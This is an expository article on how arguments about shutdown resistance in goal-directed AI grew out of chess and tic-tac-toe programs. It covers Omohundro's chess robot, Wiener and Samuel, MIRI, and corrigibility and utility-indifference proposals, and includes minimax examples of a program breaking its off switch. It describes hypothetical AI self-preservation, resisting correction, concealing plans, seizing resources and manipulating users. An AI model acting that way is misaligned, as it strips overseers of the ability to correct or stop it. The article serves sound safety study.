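# Arguing from tic-tac-toe and chess programs to the behaviour of goal-directed AI

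## The argument and where it comes from

Programs that play tic-tac-toe, checkers and chess pick their moves by estimating which one is most likely to lead to a win. Since at least 1960, writers on artificial intelligence have used such programs to reason about far more capable machines. The best-known such argument was presented in 2008 by Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to win chess games will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't win games while unplugged. If he is right, a machine with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully, and the problem extends to goals other than winning at chess.

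### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007) opened *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot and argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will show certain tendencies, including self-protection and gathering resources. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in early 2008. In the transcript of his conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he introduced the robot by referring to an earlier speaker on the ethics of military robots, who had joked that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro answered that even chess robots could do harm.

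A later version fills in the details. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the robot a utility function, which is a rule that attaches a number to every possible outcome according to how desirable it is. This one rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot then takes the action with the highest expected utility. For an action $a$ and possible outcomes $o$, that is

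$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability given the action, summed over all the outcomes.

Suppose the robot would win 1,000 more games if left alone, and a roboticist is walking over to unplug it. If the robot does nothing, it wins no more games, so its expected utility is 0. If blocking the roboticist works one time in ten, the expected utility of blocking is 100. The robot prefers blocking because it maximises expected wins, even though nobody gave it a rule about plugs or survival. If the roboticist will keep trying, stopping that person permanently has an even higher expected utility. Omohundro points out that nothing in the utility function gives a negative weight to murder.

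Omohundro applies the same calculation to other cases. Reprogramming the robot to play checkers as well would reduce the amount of chess it plays, so the robot resists the change. More computing power and money for chess books and tutors would improve its play, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. He calls the result a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

Omohundro's robot can physically get in a person's way and predict how being unplugged would affect its future results. Existing chess programs can do neither. For this reason, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a European research project, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the game. Omohundro's example therefore adds a good deal to an ordinary chess program, and it helps to consider those additions separately.

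### The steps

A system's objective is the quantity that its designers built or trained it to maximize, such as a score of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its action set is all the actions it can choose between, which for a chess engine (a program that plays chess) are the legal moves. Its world model is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions, which for a chess engine is the rules of chess. A system is goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour in new situations by asking what would best achieve some goal. An instrumental subgoal is something a system pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal, as when a chess-playing robot stays plugged in so that it can win. Shutdown resistance is any action an AI system takes that stops people from switching it off or delays them.

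With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A game program takes, from its action set, whichever action its world model predicts will best serve its objective.
2. A more capable system has a larger action set and a wider world model, which may take in its own hardware and the people who run it.
3. In some situations, the actions that best serve its objective include concealing its plans and resisting shutdown.
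4. The system will therefore take those actions, unless its objective counts against them.
5. The same holds for almost any goal, and so for capable goal-directed systems in general.

Step 1 is nearly a literal description of how chess engines work, but it is harder to apply to machines that nobody built to play a game. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He adds that he does not care what the goal is or whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Step 1 is then true of every intelligent system by definition, but whether real AI systems meet that definition is still an open question.

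Omohundro bases this prediction on the expected utility theorem from economics, which holds that an agent must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, or else other agents can exploit it. He illustrates this with an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Competitors and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. Omohundro argues that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove all its weaknesses, and would end up close to the ideal rational agent of economic theory.

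The argument therefore depends heavily on self-improvement. The theorem describes an unexploitable agent, but it is a further prediction that a given machine will become one. A system that never rewrites itself would have to become unexploitable some other way, such as through training that rewards the pursuit of goals.

Step 4 has been worded both as a prediction and as a claim about means and ends. In the 2008 talk, the robot "will try to stop you". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none once someone has turned you off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This claim about means and ends is very hard to deny, and Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining it to friends. The 2008 version is a prediction about a machine, and it comes true only if the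 machine is able to resist, can foresee what shutdown would do to its goal, and chooses accordingly. Omohundro also recalls audience members standing up, red in the face, to shout that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Some of that anger probably comes from confusing the two versions, since a critic can reject the prediction and still accept the claim about means and ends.

The "unless" in step 4 comes from Omohundro, who calls the tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The argument therefore allows for a safe chess robot, but he doubts that a quick patch will produce one. In the talk, he imagines designers who give a system a revulsion to altering its own code. The system might then build a second program to do the forbidden computations for it, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and alter that instead. His remedies are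 goals that include other people's interests, together with laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. He writes that he has seen no evidence that aligning a machine's goals with human values is extremely hard, though simple proposals tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form.

For step 5, he claims that the logic covers "almost any simple goal". He exempts goals he calls perverse, such as turning oneself off, which he considers irrelevant to most real systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended a version of this step as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the summary in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a few goals are instrumental to almost all possible final goals, so all advanced AIs will pursue them.

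The concealment in step 3 has a different origin. Omohundro's robot blocks people, steals and copies itself, but it does not hide its plans from the roboticist in either the talk or the 2013 version. Concealment is a natural extension, since a roboticist who learned of the plans would unplug the robot sooner. It also requires a more capable machine, one that can predict what a person knows and how that person would react.

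### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, drew a warning from game programs almost half a century before Omohundro. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, so people can always step in and change a machine's course.

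Wiener's evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. The most basic type of game machine, as Wiener describes it, gives fixed numerical weights to such things as pieces gained and mobility, scores each legal play, and takes the one with the highest score. A learning machine also stops playing from time to time, reviews its past games, and works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, a checkers machine could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. It could use tactics, and even a weighting of strategy, that nobody had foreseen.

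He then turned to war, where he thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch an attack. Their makers would have to train them on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave no humanity to defend. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but led to the nation's destruction. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may be bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

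Wiener warned that being able to switch the machine off might not be enough, because a machine can work through its data faster than its operators can follow, and so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operators to the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because he does not know the charm that stops it. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure, if they are going to use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

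Writers on AI risk often treat Wiener's article as an early statement of the modern argument. It does warn about badly chosen objectives, but its machines don't resist being shut down. The broom does not fight the apprentice, and the bottle factory would stop at once if its owner gave the order in time. Wiener's cases go wrong because people act too slowly or fail to foresee the consequences. He comes closest to Omohundro in a passage on slavery, where he remarks that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, but he does not derive any particular behaviour from this.

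Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In extracts quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argues that its apparent intentions are either those the human programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. He adds that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed.

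Samuel wrote the checkers program, and his account of it as it stood in 1960 is hard to fault, but it does not answer Wiener. Wiener's war machine also has no will of its own. It applies the rules it was given, and disaster follows because those rules captured the wrong purpose. It is little comfort that every intention in a machine comes from a programmer if the programmer cannot foresee what those intentions will lead to.

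Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also close to what Omohundro later called instrumental subgoals. The chess robot's subgoal of staying plugged in would be an example, since it follows from the goal of winning and a rule for choosing actions, both supplied by people. Samuel and Omohundro might agree on that origin, but they would disagree about whether a machine could arrive at a subgoal its programmer had never thought of.

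Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981, when Wiener's colleague P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on an older Wiener paper about automatic machinery. In his drafts (Samuel, 1981), he praised the older paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article, in which he saw an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. Yet he endorsed the older paper's conclusion that the machine's dangers are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". This conclusion is close to the warning about purposes that Samuel had set out to refute, and the remaining disagreement was largely over whether to blame the machine or the people.

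### The textbook and Stockfish

Russell and Norvig also discuss chess in the first chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (fourth edition), the most widely used AI textbook. They first say that chess seems unproblematic because the task comes with its objective built in. They then suppose a machine "intelligent enough to reason and act beyond the confines of the chessboard". Such a machine "might attempt" to improve its chances by hypnotising or blackmailing its opponent, bribing the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking, or hijacking extra computing power. In a footnote, they cite the human precedent of Ruy López, a chess writer who in 1561 advised players to set the board so that the sun shines in the opponent's eyes.

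Russell and Norvig describe only what a machine might do if it can act beyond the board, so they assume step 2 without trying to prove it. They do not mention the off switch in this passage. They take the example to prove that the ruses are neither unintelligent nor insane, and follow logically from making victory the machine's only objective.

Russell and Norvig criticise what they call the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine pursues it. In a laboratory, a flawed objective does little harm, because researchers can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. They can't do this with a system at work in the world, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might misbehave. Omohundro would add better terms to the utility function. Russell and Norvig would give up the fixed objective and build machines that pursue human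 objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. Such a machine has an incentive to ask permission and to defer to human control.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, uses chess differently again, starting from a real program, Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. MIRI observes that nothing the opponent does will make Stockfish drop the goal of winning, or go easy out of mercy. Its tactics, however, are extremely flexible. It anticipates obstacles well before they arise, and if someone blocks one plan, it switches at once to another.

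MIRI takes this to show that a system can behave in a goal-oriented way without human-like desires or emotions. It uses "goal-oriented" to mean only that an AI "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", which is close to goal-directedness as defined above. MIRI does not claim that Stockfish is dangerous. It writes that being goal-oriented is not enough for superintelligence, "or Stockfish would be a superintelligence".

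The step to dangerous machines rests on a separate claim, that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. Long tasks run into unexpected obstacles, and a system that completes them must keep finding ways round those obstacles. MIRI's example is an AI with the goal of moving a ball up a hill. A person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is a person who wants to switch the AI off. On this view, the AI needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, because the resistance comes from the same persistence that makes it useful. This claim is stronger than Russell and Norvig's and, unlike Omohundro's, does not depend on the machine rewriting itself.

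Stockfish is evidence that a program can pursue an end tenaciously while being flexible about the means, but the only obstacles it has ever overcome are moves on the board. It gives less support to the claim that the same tenacity would extend to obstacles such as people and off switches in a system that could perceive them. That claim comes from MIRI's account of long tasks, and it is a prediction about other systems that observers can check as those systems improve. As an early data point, MIRI reports that OpenAI's o1, which plans further ahead than earlier language models, also acts more tenaciously.

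The last difference is over where the bad objective comes from. Wiener, Omohundro and Russell and Norvig all picture people who state a purpose and later regret how they stated it. MIRI thinks developers can't yet make an AI pursue a purpose they state, even a badly stated one. Stockfish's programmers could write down what counts as a win, but the developers of a modern neural network can only reward behaviour during training, and MIRI expects the resulting goals to be unpredictable stand-ins for the ones the developers intended.

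## How tic-tac-toe and chess programs choose a move

A programmer can write the objective of tic-tac-toe as three numbers. A finished game scores +1 if X won, −1 if O won and 0 if it is a draw. The rest of a perfect tic-tac-toe program works back from those numbers to choose the next move.

### Minimax

The standard way of working back is minimax, which means choosing the move with the best result on the assumption that the opponent always replies with the move worst for you. Kauchak (2025), in *Adversarial Search*, a set of lecture slides, defines it recursively, so that the value of a position depends on the values of the positions one move later. For a program that plays X, the value of a position $s$ is

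$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{score}(s) & \text{if the game is over at } s\\[2pt] \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if X moves next}\\[2pt] \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if O moves next}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ runs over all the positions that one legal move can produce from $s$.

In one tic-tac-toe position, X holds squares 1 and 3, O holds squares 2 and 5, and it is X's turn. The numbers mark the empty squares.

```
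X O X
4 O 6
7 8 9
```

X cannot win on this move, and O needs only square 8 to complete the line 2-5-8. If X plays 4, 6, 7 or 9, O can win by playing 8, for a score of −1. O chooses the move with the lowest score, so each of those four moves is worth −1.

Square 8 takes more work to evaluate. It blocks the line, and O can then reply at 4, 6, 7 or 9. The board is now symmetrical from left to right, so 6 has the same value as 4, and 9 the same as 7.

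- If O replies at 4, O threatens 4-5-6. X has to take 6, since anything else loses at once. X now threatens 3-6-9, so O's best reply is 9, X fills the last square, and neither side has a line. The value is 0.
- If O replies at 7, O threatens nothing. Suppose X takes 9, which threatens 3-6-9. O blocks at 6, which threatens 4-5-6, and X blocks at 4. That is a draw again, and X's other two moves also come to 0.

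All O's replies are therefore worth 0, and so is square 8. The program compares 0 with four values of −1 and plays 8.

The program contains no rule about blocking. It makes X block because it calculates that every other move leads to a loss. Blocking is a small example of an instrumental subgoal that no programmer wrote down.

Minimax assumes a perfect opponent, but as Kauchak notes, X is no worse off if O plays something other than the best reply. Because of this assumption, the program scores all drawing moves equally, even when a human opponent would be more likely to slip up after one of them.

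The rules of tic-tac-toe allow 5,478 positions and 255,168 complete games. There are far more games than positions because players can reach the same position by making their moves in different orders. A computer can search the whole game tree, the branching set of all positions that can follow from a given one, in a moment. The search gives the empty board a value of 0, which means that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

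### Cutting the search short

Chess is also a game of perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole position, and it involves no chance. Every chess position therefore has an exact value too: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, joked that two perfect players would look at the board and, before making a move, either one would resign or both would agree to a draw.

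Finding the value is difficult. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly $10^3$ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives $10^{120}$ variations. He wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to calculate its first move, though his figures give about $10^{106}$. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second, 500 times the speed Shannon assumed. At that rate the calculation would still take about $10^{104}$ years. Shannon also ruled out a dictionary giving the right move for every position, because it would need about $10^{43}$ entries.

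Shannon's answer was to stop after a few moves and estimate. An evaluation function is a formula or neural network that scores a position without searching to the end of the game. If $\Delta$ stands for White's total minus Black's, his example comes to

$$\begin{aligned} f ={}& 200\,\Delta_{\text{kings}} + 9\,\Delta_{\text{queens}} + 5\,\Delta_{\text{rooks}} + 3\,\Delta_{\text{bishops and knights}} + \Delta_{\text{pawns}}\\ &- 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{weak pawns}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{mobility}} + \dots \end{aligned}$$

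The first line counts the pieces. In the second, weak pawns are doubled, backward or isolated pawns, and mobility is the number of legal moves. Minimax then runs as before, except that $f$ replaces the final score wherever the search stops.

The program now maximises a score that usually goes along with winning, rather than winning itself. Checkmate enters the formula only as the loss of a piece worth 200 points, and the program mostly chooses between positions in which both kings are safe. Shannon expected such a machine to play brilliantly up to its limits, and to "readily sacrifice a queen" if it regained more material or gave checkmate within the depth of its search. If the gain came one move beyond that depth, the program would score the same sacrifice as a blunder.

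Kauchak gives a simple evaluation function for tic-tac-toe, the number of lines still open to X minus the number still open to O. In the position above, this gives square 8 a score of 2 and every other square a score of 1. A program using it would find the right move without considering any of O's replies, but the one-point difference doesn't show that the other four moves lose immediately.

Shannon saw that an evaluation can also be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is a queen ahead for only one move. Shannon therefore wanted the machine to follow captures and other forcing moves until the position settled, and to skip plainly pointless lines. Without this selection, searching three moves by each side would require $10^9$ evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per evaluation.

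Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip lines of play without changing its choice. Suppose it has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The replies to A score 3, 12 and 8, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B can't be worth more than 2, whatever the remaining replies score, and the program moves on to C. The replies to C score 14, 5 and 2, so the program has to examine all three before it can reject C. If the 2 had come first, it could have rejected C at once. This is why chess programs do a lot of work to estimate which moves to examine first.

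### Stockfish

Stockfish is a highly refined version of Shannon's design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version in detail. That version scored a position by adding up handcrafted features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight. Its alpha-beta search went deeper on promising lines than on unpromising ones, and at the end of each line it played out unresolved captures before scoring the position. It stored the positions it had evaluated so that it did not have to repeat the work when a different order of moves led to the same position. An opening book supplied its first moves, and tables supplied perfect play once six or fewer pieces remained.

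The developers have since replaced the formula and kept the search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, from August 2020, describes a neural network that computes the value of a position from basic inputs. The developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so it learned to approximate the score from such a search without running one. In version 16.1, the Stockfish team removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, has a single network trained on hundreds of billions of positions. The scores for those positions came from a network used by Leela, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design.

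Stockfish therefore involves two objectives. During training, the network's objective was to match the scores it was given. During a game, the search looks for the move that leads to the highest evaluation it can force, with checkmate ranking above any ordinary score. The programmers wrote the rule for what counts as a win, but the network learned what counts as a good position from its training scores, so nobody can read that rule off the code as one could with Shannon's formula.

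### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Given a position $s$, its neural network produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, which helps the program choose which moves to examine, and a score $v$, which estimates how the game will end. The score runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a game tree by simulating many lines of play from the current position. At every step, a simulation favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have scored well on average so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network scores it, and that score goes into the averages of the moves that led there. Promising moves are therefore visited more and more often, and in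 matches AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

Training begins with random network weights. The program plays both sides of a game, running 800 simulations for each move and choosing moves in proportion to their visits. Once the game is over, the training procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of visits that each move received. The first term pulls the network's score towards the real outcome. The second pulls its suggestions towards the choices of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Because the search usually improves on the raw suggestions, the network learns from a slightly better player than itself, and the next search then starts from better suggestions. Silver and colleagues ran this for nine hours and 44 million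 games of chess.

The finished program examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the Stockfish of the time, and still beat it in a match. It rates each move by averaging the scores of the positions it searches after that move, whereas Stockfish uses the minimax value. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because it tends to cancel the network's errors, while minimax can carry the largest error up to the choice of move.

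AlphaZero's objective is the expected result, so a certain draw is worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. It had to learn how to pursue that objective, but the programmers supplied the rules of the game. The search uses the rules to work out what each move does, when the game is over and who has won. The rules also restrict AlphaZero to considering legal moves. The network has outputs for 4,672 conceivable chess moves, most of them illegal in any given position, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero.

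DeepMind applied the same algorithm to Go and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### MENACE

Donald Michie discussed chess programs with Alan Turing while they were codebreakers during the Second World War. Around 1960 he wanted to build a learning machine but had little hope of getting time on a computer, so he used matchboxes. His Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, or MENACE, plays tic-tac-toe and always moves first. Michie (1963) explains how it works in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*.

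1. Each of 287 matchboxes carries a drawing of one position in which the machine may have to move. Rotations and reflections of a position share a box. (Later builders count 304 such positions.)
2. Each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each essentially different move. At the start there are four beads of each colour in the box for the first move, three in those for the second, two for the third and one for the fourth.
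3. On the machine's turn, a human operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it. The colour of the bead that rolls to the front decides the move. The operator leaves that box open.
4. After a win, the operator puts each of these beads back with three more of the same colour. After a draw, each goes back with one more. After a loss, the operator confiscates them.

*Menace*, an article by Oliver Child in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, describes a game in which MENACE opens at square 2 and its human opponent takes 5. MENACE plays 1, and the opponent blocks at 3, which also threatens the diagonal 3-5-7. A minimax program would take 7, but MENACE draws a bead for square 4 and the opponent wins. The operator then removes the beads MENACE played. With Michie's starting beads, this cuts the chance of repeating the first move from 33% to 27%, the second from 25% to 18%,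 and the third from 20% to 11%. The later moves change most because their boxes hold fewer beads of each colour. Michie wanted this because a late move is more likely to have caused the loss.

With enough games, these small changes add up to much better play. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, simulated MENACE against several opponents. Before training, it won 59% of its games against a player who moved at random and lost 28%. After 4,000 games against that player, it won 86% and lost 6%. Yet the trained machine still lost 72% of its games against a perfect player, compared with 76% before training. A random player often fails to take advantage of a mistake, so MENACE had also gained beads for bad moves. When Brooks trained it against the perfect player instead, it usually learned within about 200 games to draw every time.

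MENACE does no search and has no model of the game. It doesn't represent three in a row or predict what a move will lead to. Brooks stresses that a person has to supply all of that, including deciding when the game is over and telling MENACE who won. Step 1 of the argument about AI assumes a program that predicts the results of its actions, which describes minimax, Stockfish and AlphaZero well, but not MENACE. MENACE's moves come to serve the goal of winning because the operator's bead rule rewarded moves that had happened to win.

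### An inventory

| Program | Action set | World model | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax for tic-tac-toe | The empty squares | The rules, plus the assumption of a perfect opponent | The final score: +1, 0 or −1 |
| Stockfish | The legal chess moves | The rules, plus the assumption that the opponent picks the reply with the worst evaluation for Stockfish | The highest evaluation it can force, with checkmate above everything else |
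| AlphaZero | The legal moves of the game it was trained on | The rules, with its own network guiding both sides' moves | The expected result, between −1 and +1 |
| MENACE | The moves whose beads remain in the box | None | Three extra beads for a win, one for a draw, and a lost bead for a defeat |

Omohundro's chess robot takes account of the computer, the opponent as a person, the off switch and the next game, none of which appears in this table.

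Some of the code around the search deals with the computer. Stockfish 19 detects its processor and uses the version of its code that runs fastest on it, and a chess engine in a timed game has to stop searching when its time is up. But no branch of the game tree leads to a faster processor or more search time, so the search cannot choose either.

These programs treat the opponent only as a source of replies. Minimax and Stockfish assume it will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and AlphaZero uses the same network to choose moves for both sides. The bead counts in MENACE come to reflect the habits of whoever it trains against, as Brooks's results show, but MENACE keeps no separate record of that player.

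These programs sometimes stop playing. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, and Stockfish resigned when its own evaluation put it nine pawns down for ten moves in a row. Stockfish 19 shuts itself down if given an invalid position. MENACE "resigns", as Chalkdust puts it, when the box it needs is empty. In each case a fixed rule ends the game or the program. Being switched off is not a position on the board, so the search never compares stopping with carrying on.

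Omohundro's robot blocks the roboticist so that it can play future games, but the values that minimax, Stockfish and AlphaZero compute cover only the current game. After a game ends, AlphaZero's training procedure and MENACE's operator use the result to change later play, in MENACE's case through its boxes, but neither program ever picks a move for the sake of a later game.

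## When winning gives a reason to resist being switched off

Suppose a programmer adds an off switch to a chess program's game tree, and an action that disables it. Four numbers then determine whether disabling the switch helps the program win.

Count a win as 1 and anything else as 0. If nobody interferes, the player wins with probability $p$. With probability $q$ somebody switches it off before the game is over, and its objective then gives it a score of $u$. Disabling the switch always works but lowers the chance of winning by $c$, perhaps because it takes time that the player needs for the game. The expected scores are

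$$\text{leave the switch alone: } (1-q)p+qu \qquad\qquad \text{disable it: } p-c$$

and disabling is better exactly when

$$q(p-u)>c.$$

The left-hand side is the chance of a shutdown multiplied by what the player would lose by it.

With $p=0.8$, $q=0.1$, $u=0$ and $c=0.02$, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.72 and disabling it is worth 0.78, so the player disables it. If $q$ falls to 0.01, leaving it alone is worth 0.792, so the player no longer disables it. If $u=p$, the player scores as much for a shutdown as it expects from playing on. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 however likely a shutdown is, which is more than disabling it is worth for any $c>0$.

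The result also depends on how many future games the objective counts. Suppose the player expects to win 800 of its next 1,000 games, a shutdown would prevent it from playing any of them, and disabling the switch still lowers its expected wins by only 0.02. Disabling the switch then raises its expected wins overall whenever $q$ is above 0.02/800, or one in 40,000.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a more general version. Suppose an agent that maximises expected utility has a shutdown button, and some action sacrifices a little utility but makes people less likely to press the button. The agent prefers that action if the utility of shutting down is below a certain threshold. In the example above, the threshold is $p-c/q$, or 0.6 with the first set of numbers. They add that such an action need not be sinister. For instance, an agent might take extra care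 over the safety of a program it is writing, and so reassure the people watching it.

### Four requirements

The inequality gives a player a reason to disable its switch only if all of the following hold.

1. Its action set includes something that prevents or delays a shutdown.
2. Its world model connects that action with staying on, and staying on with winning.
3. Its objective scores a shutdown lower than carrying on, so that $p>u$.
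4. The cost is smaller than $q(p-u)$.

Stockfish fails the first three: it has no action that affects the switch, no model of what the switch does, and no value for $u$. An operator might record an interrupted game as a loss, but the search would never use that score. The drawbacks of resisting are therefore irrelevant, and a faster computer or a deeper search would change none of this. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a similar point in *The Shutdown Problem* about MuZero, a later DeepMind game program. MuZero has no model of people shutting it down and no way to prevent them, so its preferences, if it has any, make no difference.

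A game program needs only small changes to meet the requirements. In the minimax program for tic-tac-toe, we can add an operator who may switch X off after its first turn, score a shutdown as −1, and let X spend its first turn breaking the switch instead of marking a square. Minimax scores each action as if everyone else will do whatever is worst for X, so it treats the operator as certain to press the switch, and all nine opening squares score −1. Breaking the switch lets O mark first, but X can still force a draw, so this action scores 0 and the program chooses it. If the programmer had scored a shutdown as 0, all ten actions would have tied.

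This program is no more intelligent than the original. It resists because the programmer gave it an action, a rule linking that action to the result, and a bad score for shutdown.

A diagram can show whether a system might have such an incentive, even when the probabilities and utilities are unknown. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a decision problem as a network whose arrows run from causes to effects. They say an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision's effect on that variable, taken apart from the decision's other effects, changes its expected utility. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

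The chess robot's action affects whether it is switched off, which affects how many games it plays, and those games determine its utility. Stockfish's moves may also affect whether it is switched off, since a dull game could prompt the operator to close the program. But being switched off doesn't affect the evaluation that Stockfish's search maximises.

One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its choice of posts can change the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so it has an incentive to manipulate those opinions. One proposed remedy is to reward it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system can still change the user's opinions, but it gains nothing by doing so. Designers can therefore remove an incentive by changing the objective, even when they can't remove the action.

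Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. The diagram is the same whether $q$ is 0.1 or 0.01, so it can't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it must already know the causal relationships. Everitt and colleagues also distinguish controlling a variable from responding to it. A safe system should respond to its shutdown button by stopping when someone presses it, but have no reason to control whether anyone does.

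### Making a shutdown worth as much as a win

Given this inequality, an obvious fix is to set $u$ equal to $p$. Stuart Armstrong proposed a method of this kind in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines an AI that people do not fully trust, with explosives attached to it and a person ready to detonate them. If the AI prefers not to blow up, it has a reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving. Armstrong would adjust its utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. The AI might still misbehave, but it would probably leave the detonator alone, because seizing it would only complicate its plan.

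A fixed value of $u$ doesn't work because $p$ changes during the game. Suppose the programmer sets $u$ at 0.8, and the player then loses its queen and its chance of winning drops to 0.3. Shutdown is now worth more than playing on, so the player has a reason to bring it about. Soares, Armstrong and their co-authors prove this as the counterpart of their first theorem. They point out that it could be very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that after a setback such an AI "would mash the shutdown button".

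Soares and colleagues therefore examine a design that keeps adjusting the balance. It has one utility function for normal operation, $U_N$, and another that rewards shutting down, $U_S$. For a first action $a$, the agent's total utility is

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a].$$

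The correction $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown itself. Provably, this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not give up any utility, however small the amount, to make a press more or less likely.

The player has no reason to protect the button either. With $u=p$, the inequality reduces to $0>c$, so the player disables the switch if that brings any benefit. If the switch's circuit draws power that would raise the player's winning chances by 0.001, the player will take it. Soares and his co-authors give the example of an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines halt when someone presses the button.

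A stranger fault comes from the conditional expectation in the formula. The agent values each action by how well things go in the cases where the button is not pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the only cases left to count are heads, and the plan is worth 10 under the formula. A chess player built this way would arrange to be switched off in every lost position.

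One could instead try to raise $c$ by penalising any interference with the switch. Soares and his co-authors expect this to work poorly. The agent still gains by influencing the people around it, so it has a reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition of interference doesn't cover, and they consider it a mistake for that search to run at all. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Shutdown is also hard to define, since halting every machine on a building site at once might endanger people nearby.

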